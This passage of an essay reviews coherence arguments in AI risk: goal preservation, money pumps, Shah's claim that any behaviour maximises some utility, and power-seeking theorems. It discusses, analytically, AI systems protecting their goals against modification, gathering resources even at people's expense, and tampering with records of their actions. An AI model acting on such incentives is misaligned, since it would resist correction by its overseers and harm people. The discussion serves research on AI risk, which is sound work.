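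Not every learning system fits these models. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions that the argument requires:

- The agent must predict future situations and evaluate them by its current utility function. Model-free systems, which learn what an action is worth without predicting where it leads, do not.
- It must predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour. A standard method called Q-learning fails here, because it values each action as if the best possible actions would follow.
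- Its reward function must not itself favour modification, which is harder to guarantee if the system has learned that function from data.

An agent with an incentive to preserve its reward function may still fail to do so. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which this happened.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she still paints as she should on the first day, and on the second she no longer wants the wall blue. On their view, she has made no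 mistake on either day.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied that the agent's mistake is not pressing the button, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one unless she keeps that goal. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue whatever she prefers by then. Southan answered that the argument is about what rationality requires and does not predict what agents will do. He accepted that an AI system might well protect its goals for other reasons. A forecast must therefore depend on whether developers will build systems that judge the future by their present goals.

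### Changing a goal in order to bargain

Omohundro allowed an exception: an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, if this would deter attackers. Miller and colleagues extend the idea to promises. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for treating it well. The AI would gain nothing by giving her the reward afterwards, so she does not believe the promise and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise would greatly lower its own utility, Alice would trust it, and the AI would better achieve its original goal.

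Haggling can also give an agent an incentive to change its preferences. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they agree how to split $100. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, though two such agents would both leave with nothing. In all these cases, the incentive exists only if others can observe at least part of the agent's utility function and the agent cares how they treat it, so an AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else would not have it.

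Miller and colleagues present their cases as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better, so its goals would depend on its intelligence. The cases also show that an agent that judges every change by its present goal will not always keep that goal.

A series of such changes can even turn an agent against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to give both products half the weight. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If fighting would leave 60 of each product and giving in would lead to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then by their new goal fighting is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 =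 60 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. The former paperclip maximiser gives in and comes to hate paperclips, although it approved of each change at the time.

The agent could have protected itself by deciding in advance to refuse any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But its allies might then trust it less, because its old goal would still partly guide what it did. So even an agent that reasons perfectly about its goals may have to choose between keeping them and gaining the cooperation it needs to achieve them.

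### Changes of value that people welcome

In the goal-preservation argument, an agent judges new values only by its present ones. Several philosophers think this misdescribes how people reasonably change. L. A. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can't know what it will be like, and that the experience may alter what they care about. Their present preferences are therefore a poor guide, and they may have to decide whether they want to discover who they would become. Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they do not yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love music. The student already has a vague sense that there is something worth loving, and counts on the class to make it clearer.

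Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves. Suppose someone now rates parenthood at 3 and staying childless at 6. Having a child would raise their rating of parenthood to 10, while staying childless would lower their rating of childlessness to 5. They should stay childless if only their present values count. If they give their present and future selves equal weight, parenthood scores (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and childlessness (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, so they should have the child.

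The calculation assumes that a utility of 10 is worth the same to one self as to another, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not establish. Without further restrictions, it would also favour acquiring values that are easy to satisfy, like the agent that switches to staples. None of these accounts shows that an agent makes a mistake by its own standards when it protects its present goals. But they describe agents that plan sensibly while allowing their values to change, so we cannot tell from a machine's competence alone whether it would resist a change to its values.

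### Agents that want to be stable

Thoma uses several examples to defend her claim that the core requirements of decision theory bind only agents who want stable choice dispositions. In one, a renter starts in apartment A and prefers C to B and B to A. They move to B and then to C. Their priorities then shift, and they now prefer A to C enough to pay a small fee to move back. Their ranking was transitive at every moment, but they still lost money. Both rankings were reasonable ways of weighing up the apartments, so their underlying desires gave them no reason to stick to either.

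An agent can also avoid such losses without a transitive ranking. Thoma uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with many settings. Each step up brings more money and a barely noticeable increase in pain. He prefers every setting to the one before it, but he prefers the first to the last, which is agonising. To avoid reaching the last setting, he only has to prefer setting 300 to 301 when someone offers him 301. He can keep his other preferences and adjust them later if another series of offers could lead to a loss.

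A stable, transitive ranking would protect him even if he forgot earlier offers or could not foresee later ones. But if he had settled on 300, it would also make him refuse 301 even when nobody was going to offer him anything higher. Thoma concludes that his desires about money and pain do not decide between the two strategies. If he also wants to be settled in his choices, that desire favours sticking to one ranking, and the threat of a money pump then gives him a reason to make that ranking transitive. She makes a parallel argument about the sure-thing principle.

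Thoma finds this desire neither strange nor uncommon, but instrumental rationality cannot require it, because instrumental rationality places no constraints on what agents want. She also finds it somewhat ironic that many decision theorists reject resolute choice, when their own requirements apply only to an agent that wants a more thorough kind of stability.

Her 2024 paper describes a way for an agent to keep even a stable cycle of preferences without taking the loss. One option covers another if the agent prefers it to the other and it also beats everything the other beats. The rule is that the agent must never end a series of trades with a covered option. The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to one lump and a cent less money, and both beat two lumps, so the first covers the second. The drinker may end up with any of the three original cups but may not pay to get one back. The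 rule sometimes makes them act against a preference, and it applies to whole series of choices, so anyone who thinks rationality concerns only one moment at a time will reject it.

This weakens the first step of the coherence argument. Agents that satisfy the axioms at every moment can follow dominated strategies if their preferences change, and agents with cyclic preferences can avoid such strategies if their preferences change at the right time. Defenders could reply that advanced systems will protect their goals and so keep their preferences stable. But the goal-preservation argument starts with an agent that already evaluates the future by a single utility function, and the coherence argument was supposed to show that advanced systems will do this. Using each argument to support the other would be circular.

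Stable preferences would need some other source, such as a design choice or a training process that rewards stability. Developers cannot assume that language models have stable preferences, because the models' choices can shift from one context to another.

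## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility

We can always find a utility function that a system maximises, even if its choices shift from one context to the next, as long as we let the function take the context into account. In 2018, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based an objection to the coherence argument on this fact. He showed that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. If he is right, knowing that a system is a maximiser does not tell us whether it pursues goals, so step 4 of the argument needs another premise.

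### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's construction starts with an agent's policy, which specifies the action it would take after every possible history. A history is the whole sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up these scores over time. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get.

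Take a robot with a random number generator wired to its motors. Suppose it runs for three steps and happens to twitch left, right, right. If we treat that list as its policy, some of the possible sequences score as follows:

| Twitches | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Left, right, right | 3 |
| Left, right, left | 2 |
| Right, right, left | 1 |
| Right, left, left | 0 |

The robot got the highest possible score, so it maximised U. If it had broken down at the second step, a function that gave 1 to breaking down then would have fitted its behaviour just as well.

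A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its motors and power supply, but the random robot does nothing to protect them. We also had to watch it twitch before we could write down U, so U could not help us predict what it would do.

Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent machine like this, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and the axioms do not imply it. He also imagines a world without chance, where an AI system can predict everything exactly. A capable system should be no less dangerous there, yet the axioms about lotteries would have almost nothing to apply to, leaving little more than transitivity. It would be very strange if transitivity alone implied that AI systems will take over the world.

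The construction needs a correction for environments that can end, as a co-author of an earlier paper containing the same idea pointed out in the comments on Shah's post. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch once and then press its own off switch, but to go on twitching until step ten if it ever fails to press it. Following the policy earns 1 + 1 = 2. Failing to press the switch earns 0 at step two but 1 at each of the eight remaining steps, for a total of 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. The policy therefore does not maximise U. Setting the score to 0 from the first departure onwards fixes this, because failing to press the switch then earns only 1. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming an environment that never ends.

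### When two options count as the same

Dreier had raised a similar problem in 1996. Suppose an agent chooses an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday, and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. These choices form a cycle only if Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple count as the same option. They differ because Wednesday's apple came two days later, after the agent had already had an apple and a banana, and the alternative was a cherry instead of a banana. Dreier concluded that behaviour alone cannot reveal intransitive preferences.

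The same reasoning defeats money-pump arguments. The coffee drinker who pays a cent to get back the original cup now has "one lump of sugar after three swaps". They may prefer this to "one lump of sugar and no swaps", in which case they paid for something they wanted.

Sometimes a finer description of an outcome is clearly right. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, so he has good reason to distinguish that from staying at home when climbing isn't an option. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) contrasts him with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. The cycle disappears if we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which goes at the top of his ranking, and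 "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which goes at the bottom. Any cycle can be removed this way, so transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences unless we limit how outcomes can be described.

Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This excuses Maurice but perhaps not Herb. But rationality then requires more than consistency, because someone has to judge which preferences are reasonable. That judgment can be hard. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after turning down a climbing trip, and it is unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to treat this as a separate outcome.

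Dreier's own solution uses preferences that no actual choice could reveal. Maurice ranks staying at home after turning down Rome above visiting Rome, and visiting Rome above mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to rank staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying at home would mean turning it down too. But he can imagine the choice and report what he would prefer. Filipović objects that Herb could report whatever hypothetical preferences the rule demands, and his investments would look just as circular as before. Filipović would give up fine descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some domains but not in others.

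Describing outcomes so finely also undermines the theorem that was supposed to supply the utility function. Wedgwood points out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that the theorem requires the same outcome to appear in different lotteries. We found the utility of the raffle's bicycle by comparing it with several different chances of a piano. If the bicycle counts as a different outcome whenever the alternative changes, we can't combine those comparisons. Shah's construction doesn't need the theorem, because it copies U directly from the policy.

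### States of the world instead of histories

An obvious remedy is to require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this remedy while assessing Shah's argument, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only location and money matter, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started, but if the whole trip matters, they may have wanted the round trip itself.

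The restriction gives the axioms content, but it excludes sensible goals. Ngo describes an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. Whether this has happened can't be determined from any single state of the world, because records can disappear or be forged. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely remembering the rest. People who care about keeping promises or not lying also care about how an outcome comes about, in addition to the outcome itself.

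Even this restriction does not rule out enough, for several reasons:

- The world is never in exactly the same state twice. By the time the traveller is back in San Francisco, they are older and have new memories, so a strict observer still can't find a cycle.
- An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without making a mistake, so every record of behaviour fits that agent.
- If the agent cannot see the whole state, an observer can explain any finite record by giving it strange enough beliefs. The traveller may have thought each time that a fortune was waiting in the next city.

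We normally ignore such possibilities. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind. But that judgement relies on our sense of which differences matter, and the axioms do not require an agent to share it.

One of Ngo's readers proposed a more principled way to group outcomes. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no optimiser in our world, such as a company or a training process, is likely to select for one over the other. No such optimiser is likely to select for a robot twitching left, right, right over right, left, left, so these sequences would count as one outcome, and no utility function could assign more utility to the one that occurred. This rules out Shah's function, but it also makes the argument depend on what people and training processes actually select for, which is the kind of empirical premise that Shah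 said was missing.

### Asking what the agent would have done

Wentworth has suggested looking at everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. He thinks researchers can often find this out in practice. With software, they can restart the system from the same saved state and change one option at a time, so that it has no memory of earlier trials.

More observations alone cannot rule out that an agent is maximising some utility, because Shah's construction already uses the agent's action after every possible history. They can help once we agree which options count as the same. If a system is restarted before each choice and chooses the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry and the cherry over the apple, it is much harder to explain the cycle by differences in time or memory. Someone could still insist that an apple offered with a cherry is a different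 option from an apple offered with a banana.

We could also ask an agent how it ranks whole histories and lotteries over them. Its answers might violate transitivity or independence, so the axioms would rule some answers out. But the twitching robot can't answer. We might define its preference as whatever it would choose given plenty of time to think, but Shah replies that we could say the same of a thermostat or a rock.

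Shah accepts that the claim would no longer be trivial if we knew what a system would do in every possible situation. But he doubts that this helps the original argument, which is meant to cover any sufficiently intelligent system. To learn what a system would do in other situations, we have to study that particular system.

### Requiring a simple goal

Shah's function is as complicated as the behaviour it describes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising expected utility. To predict the robot, a program only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and chose those that maximised U would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, by contrast, is usually easiest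 to predict as something trying to win.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar idea, based on Dennett's stances, into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One hypothesis is that the triangle is a device, which reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. The other is that it is an agent, which usually takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer starts with equal confidence in both and updates by Bayes' rule:

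P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to a path, so a lower score means a better explanation. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
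| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle can waste a lot of steps and still be classified as an agent, because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to take it to such an awkward spot. It can also be classified as an agent when it switches goals. On one path it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The description of it as an agent with a single goal scored 92.1, the description of it as a device scored 64.5, and the description of it as an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3, where lower is better.

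The random path gives a probability of 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, but neither explanation is good. Guessing that each of the four directions is equally likely would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either.

Shah's function would have fitted the random path perfectly, but it was not among the four goals. To generalise the method, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each utility function a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A function that copies 100 random moves needs two bits for each, or 200 bits, so its weight is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is also 138.6. The penalty for the function's length therefore cancels the gain from its perfect fit, and it explains the path no better than guessing.

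This seems to be the best answer to the claim that everything is a maximiser, but it changes what the word means. Whether something is an agent depends on the observer's list of goals and background knowledge. The wall-following triangle might have done better as an agent if "avoid walls" had been on the list. An agent in this sense also doesn't need a stored goal. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can play well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues still think it is far simpler to say that the network wants to win than to list its weights.

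Shah objects that the simplicity test also picks out harmless systems. Many people without technical training find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One could reply that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, since a mouse also has goals and is not dangerous. Another reader thought the test would be little help in judging a proposed AI design, because to apply it we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with how various maximisers behave. By then we could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive us.

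### Caring only about how things end

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, separate an agent's choices from what it values, so that calling it a utility maximiser rules out some behaviour. The agent's action at each step fully determines the world's next state. The agent sees the whole state, and its choice may depend only on that state and the time. Only the state at a final time T has value.

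In this setting, some policies are optimal only if every final state is equally good. For example, a robot in a house with a kitchen, a library and a hall can move to any room at each step, but it always stays where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it could reach the library and doesn't. For this to be optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the library. When it starts in the library, the reverse must hold. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so all three must have the same value. By contrast, a robot that always heads for the library is optimal if the library is worth 1 and the other rooms 0.

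The proof extends this reasoning to earlier steps. The value of being in state S at time t is the best value the agent can still reach:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among states S′ that it can reach from S in one step

Suppose the agent can reach either A or B from each of two states, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable at that time, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must be equally valuable too. If final state X ties with Y, and Y ties with Z, all three are equal. If chains of such ties connect every final state, only uniform values fit the policy. Otherwise, we can construct a utility function that fits by grouping the tied states, ranking the groups by the agent's choices, and numbering them in order.

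The proof uses no trades or dealers, and a version of it covers approximately optimal agents. It does not cover uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say that it fails if the agent cannot see the whole state. It also assumes that there are no rewards before the end. If we could reward each step as we liked, we could reward whatever the policy does, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence substantially constrains agents that try to influence things far from their present actions.

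Preferences over final states can still depend on history if the description of the final state includes it. In a discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one reader imagined an agent that goes to prize room A if it enters by the front door and to prize room B if it enters by the side door. If only the room counts, the two rooms must be equally good. But if the final state includes which door the agent used, there are four final states, and the agent may like to walk straight ahead. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, made the more general point that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever lead to the same state, any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends. Wentworth accepted this.

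Byrnes doubts that this matters much in the real world, where different routes often lead to the same result, as far as anyone can measure. For example, an agent that cares what a record of its actions will contain in 2050 could do anything it liked for years and then tamper with the record.

Another reader asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to have goals of this kind. Wentworth answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if maximising something far away. That is plausible, and such a system is far more worrying than the twitching robot. But the theorem assumes that the agent values distant results, so it can't show that advanced systems will value them.

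### From maximising to seeking resources

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. The twitching robot shows that this can't be true of every utility function. Two attempts to make the argument precise each add a condition.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assume that extra resources would let the agent carry out a strategy with strictly higher utility than any it could manage without them. Every optimal strategy therefore uses the extra resources. In their model, if a region contains things the agent doesn't care about but can burn to achieve more elsewhere, the agent will burn those things, even if people live in the region. The twitching robot doesn't meet the condition, because it already scores 3 out of 3 and no extra metal or electricity could raise that.

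Alex Turner instead asks what most goals would lead to. He assigns rewards to states at random and considers agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. When these agents act optimally, they tend to keep more final states within reach. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and cares only about where it ends up. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each final state has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so the hallway is the better choice for three quarters of such reward functions.

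The result does not cover every reward function, and what counts as typical depends on how we describe outcomes. If we instead draw utilities at random for the robot's eight possible sequences of three twitches, each sequence is equally likely to be the best. A robot that maximises these utilities therefore twitches in an arbitrary order, just like the original robot. Turner grants that developers do not draw rewards from his distribution, but he thinks we can still learn a good deal from his theorems about the pressures that optimisation creates.

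### What remains of the argument

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, accepts Shah's central point but thinks he misread Yudkowsky. She reads Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent pursues goals and arguing that we should then model it as maximising expected utility. She adds that this conclusion is not very useful by itself, because it is empty until someone restricts the utility function. She sees this as a reason to look for a better mathematical setting than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

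Shah largely agrees about what the theorems can do. He thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but that the theorems don't support this prediction. He and Kosoy disagree more about whether useful planning requires a goal. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds good routes for people to follow without trying to gain resources. Kosoy replies that Google Maps uses a model its designers gave it, whereas a general system would have to build its own model of the world and would discover that resources are useful. She also thinks it makes little difference who carries out the plan, since a person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is only an extension of the machine. Her first reply explains how a system could learn that resources are useful, but it doesn't show that a system asked only for a plan would want any.

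Wentworth would apply coherence theorems to particular systems. A bacterium searching for food has to use limited energy efficiently, so he expects the theorems to yield falsifiable predictions about it. Shah has no problem with this, because it is often obvious what counts as a resource for a particular system. He objects to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent.

Ngo concludes that Shah is broadly right. The axioms concern hypothetical choices at one moment, while Yudkowsky's forecast is about what agents with limited information do over time. Ngo found that each way of extending coherence to such behaviour either made all behaviour coherent or required extra judgements about what matters. He prefers to predict behaviour by asking how goal-directed a system is. He acknowledges that this notion is subjective, but it doesn't rule out goals like the author's or the musician's.

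Yudkowsky replies that training would remove odd preferences over histories. Grace (2021) also defends a link between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Both replies depend on what shapes a system's preferences as it develops, which the axioms do not specify.

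## Whether AI systems are under pressure to become coherent

Omohundro expected capable AI systems to repair their own preferences. In papers from 2007 and 2008, he argued that a system able to rewrite its code would look for and remove weaknesses that wasted its resources. In one of his examples, which resembles Ngo's traveller, someone whose preferences among three cities form a cycle wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. A system that noticed itself doing this would change the preferences responsible, because they left it less time and money for everything else it wanted. Omohundro thought such a system would eventually express its goals as a utility function, which it would then protect.

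Unlike the theorems, this prediction assumes that the system can find and fix the weakness, and that the repair is worth the effort.

Thornley found that Omohundro's derivation was missing two axioms, completeness and continuity, and both affect the forecast. A self-improving system could remove every exposure to sure losses and still have a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, as long as it remembered what it had turned down. It could also still consider money only when the risk of death was equal.

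Omohundro also assumed goals from the start. As Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro argued that such a system would become a maximiser, but did not try to show that a system without goals would acquire any.

### A hospital that prices lives

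Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, does not depend on a system rewriting itself. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money at all. His options include the following:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
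| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver transplant for a five-year-old | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To avoid every mistake of this kind, he has to accept options below some cost per life and reject those above it, leaving aside any too big for his remaining budget. He then behaves as if he had put a price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one. Suppose he accepts everything under $500,000 per life, rejects everything over $600,000 and has no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his behaviour equally well, so we can't conclude that he has a particular number in mind.

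Yudkowsky allows Robert to care more about children than about pensioners, as long as he has a consistent rate of exchange between their lives. He uses fruit to show what happens without one. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

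Anyone who spends a limited resource on many things they want faces Robert's problem, and an advanced AI system probably would too. But the example assumes that the agent wants to save lives and cares only about how many it saves.

Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments rather than theorems, and he accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that it may still make sense to treat a machine as having a coherent ranking, because if it goes in circles only where avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't see the circles either. As Shah summarises the reasoning, a superintelligent agent could notice any failure of coherence that we could. It might leave some failures that were not worth fixing, but we would not be able to find any that we could exploit.

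An agent can notice an inconsistency without wanting to remove it, which is a weak point in this argument. Many people keep their preferences in the Allais problem after someone explains that they conflict with the independence axiom. An observer who assumes that a machine has one fixed ranking will also mispredict what it does next whenever an inconsistency they couldn't detect affects its behaviour.

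### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Bales examines the forecast in the most detail. In his reconstruction, the argument has three premises: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a sure loss, advanced AI systems will not be open to sure losses, and knowing that a system acts like an expected utility maximiser helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three and then asks what could replace them.

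Bales challenges the premise about sure losses by appealing to continuity, the axiom for which nobody has found a full money pump. A dealer can at most get an agent that violates continuity to pay for tiny reductions in some terrible risk. Bales doubts that advanced systems will also avoid this behaviour. A system designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed amount for any reduction in its probability. Such a system would not be easy to exploit, because if a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider that the stranger was probably lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

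A defender could instead drop continuity, since mathematicians have modelled agents without it, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Bales thinks the second option is worth taking seriously. He is also more optimistic than Thornley about a sure-loss argument for completeness. He suspects that one succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, though he does not defend this view.

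Even if every violation of the axioms led to a possible loss, advanced systems might not remove them all. Companies face strong competitive pressure to make good decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's ranking is transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Governments can go through similar cycles as parties replace one another in office. Bales infers that this kind of exploitability either does little harm in practice or has benefits that make up for it.

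Bales also questions whether greater intelligence brings greater coherence. People violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. This may be because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He describes both comparisons as suggestive rather than decisive.

His main argument weighs the benefits of being immune to money pumps against the drawbacks. A trader can only pump a system if they know its preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods. For example, a trader needs some of a rare mineral to exploit someone's inconsistent preferences about it. Immunity also gives less protection than one might expect, because a determined trader can use other methods that work even on agents that satisfy every axiom. Fraudsters lie, powerful countries make threats, and investors profit from knowing more about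 the stock market than the people they trade with.

Coherence still has some benefit. Events can lead an incoherent agent through a losing series of choices even if nobody intends it, and a rival that could read an AI system's code might find weaknesses that no human trader would. But making a system coherent takes effort, and if the system loses more money through bad investments than through cyclic preferences, developers would do better to put that effort into teaching it finance.

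An AI system with cyclic preferences can have a reason not to train its successor to have transitive ones. Suppose the older system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while the successor would have a transitive ranking with A above C. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the older system would regard as paying for a worse outcome. If the older system cares which outcomes occur, regardless of who brings them about, it has a reason not to give the successor that ranking. Omohundro's self-improving system could face the same conflict when deciding how to rewrite itself.

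### The cost of computing consistent values

Keeping preferences consistent also takes computation. Suppose a system describes each situation by 30 yes-or-no features, which allows about a billion (2³⁰) possible situations. If each feature adds a fixed amount of value, 30 numbers are enough to rank every situation. But if the value of each feature depends on all the others, the system may need a separate number for each situation. It also has to estimate how likely each of its actions is to lead to each situation.

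Bales discusses researchers' argument that maximising expected utility is intractable for agents with detailed enough models of the world. Acting *as if* one were maximising it would be no easier, because an agent that always made the right choice would somehow have solved the same intractable problem. He doesn't think this settles the question. A system can use a coarser description of the world or an approximate method, much as a chess program cuts its search short and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. But a coarser description leaves out details that may matter, and a closer approximation takes more computing.

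Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He gives no figures for either, so this is a judgement. But his conclusion is easy to believe because it requires only that the last few inconsistencies not be worth removing.

### What Bales keeps

Bales still thinks that development will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that avoid sure losses. The push should be strongest in situations where a system often finds itself and where someone is likely to exploit it. A system that works among people might therefore look coherent in most of its dealings with them but be much less consistent elsewhere.

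Knowing that a system is fully coherent would by itself help us little in predicting what it will do, because any behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's construction shows. We would also need to know something about what the system wants. Bales suggests that studying today's methods may show what goals they tend to produce, if developers build advanced systems with descendants of those methods. Bales also suggests that there may be general reasons to expect fairly simple goals, since these are easier to compute.

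The scope of a goal also matters. A system that values every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would probably behave like Omohundro's chess machine.

Once researchers know this much about a system's goals, the formal model may not add much. It might be enough to know what the goals are and that the system pursues them fairly competently. Bales would use expected utility theory alongside less formal accounts of goal-directedness, game theory for dealings between AI systems, people and institutions, and perhaps models from cognitive science. He expects all of them to leave out important things and some to be misleading.

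### A pressure instead of a proof

Grace defends a conclusion close to the one Bales keeps, but connects it directly to goal-directed behaviour. She objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while forecasting requires probabilities. Even if every behaviour is compatible with maximising some utility function, so that coherence rules none out, coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

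AI systems could become coherent because they reform their own preferences, because developers or selection processes favour coherent agents, or because coherent agents do better in competition. Grace concentrates on agents that reform themselves. An outsider can always invent preferences that fit what an agent did, but this does not resolve a conflict between the agent's actual preferences.

In one of her examples, Assistant-Bot is arranging a gym membership for its user. It offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these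 aims differently in each comparison, its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change how it chooses.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy where they are. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

She expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, with less conflict. An agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. The reformed agent will also waste less effort. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities spends a lot of effort undoing earlier policies. An agent that stops working against itself in this way has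 more effect on the world, so Grace thinks that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively, and few agents would reform themselves into something like the twitching robot.

She does not say how strong this pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, although a computer system may be easier to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, provided the system is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with.

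Ngo replied that researchers first need to explain what it means for a real-world agent to be a coherent maximiser. He thinks this is the main gap, and that a better probabilistic argument would not fill it. Grace had appealed to internal preferences, but she admits it is often unclear what inside a system counts as a preference. Her disagreement with Shah was smaller than it first appeared, because she had taken coherence arguments to explain how weak goals become strong ones, while Shah was asking why a system would have goals at all.

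### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

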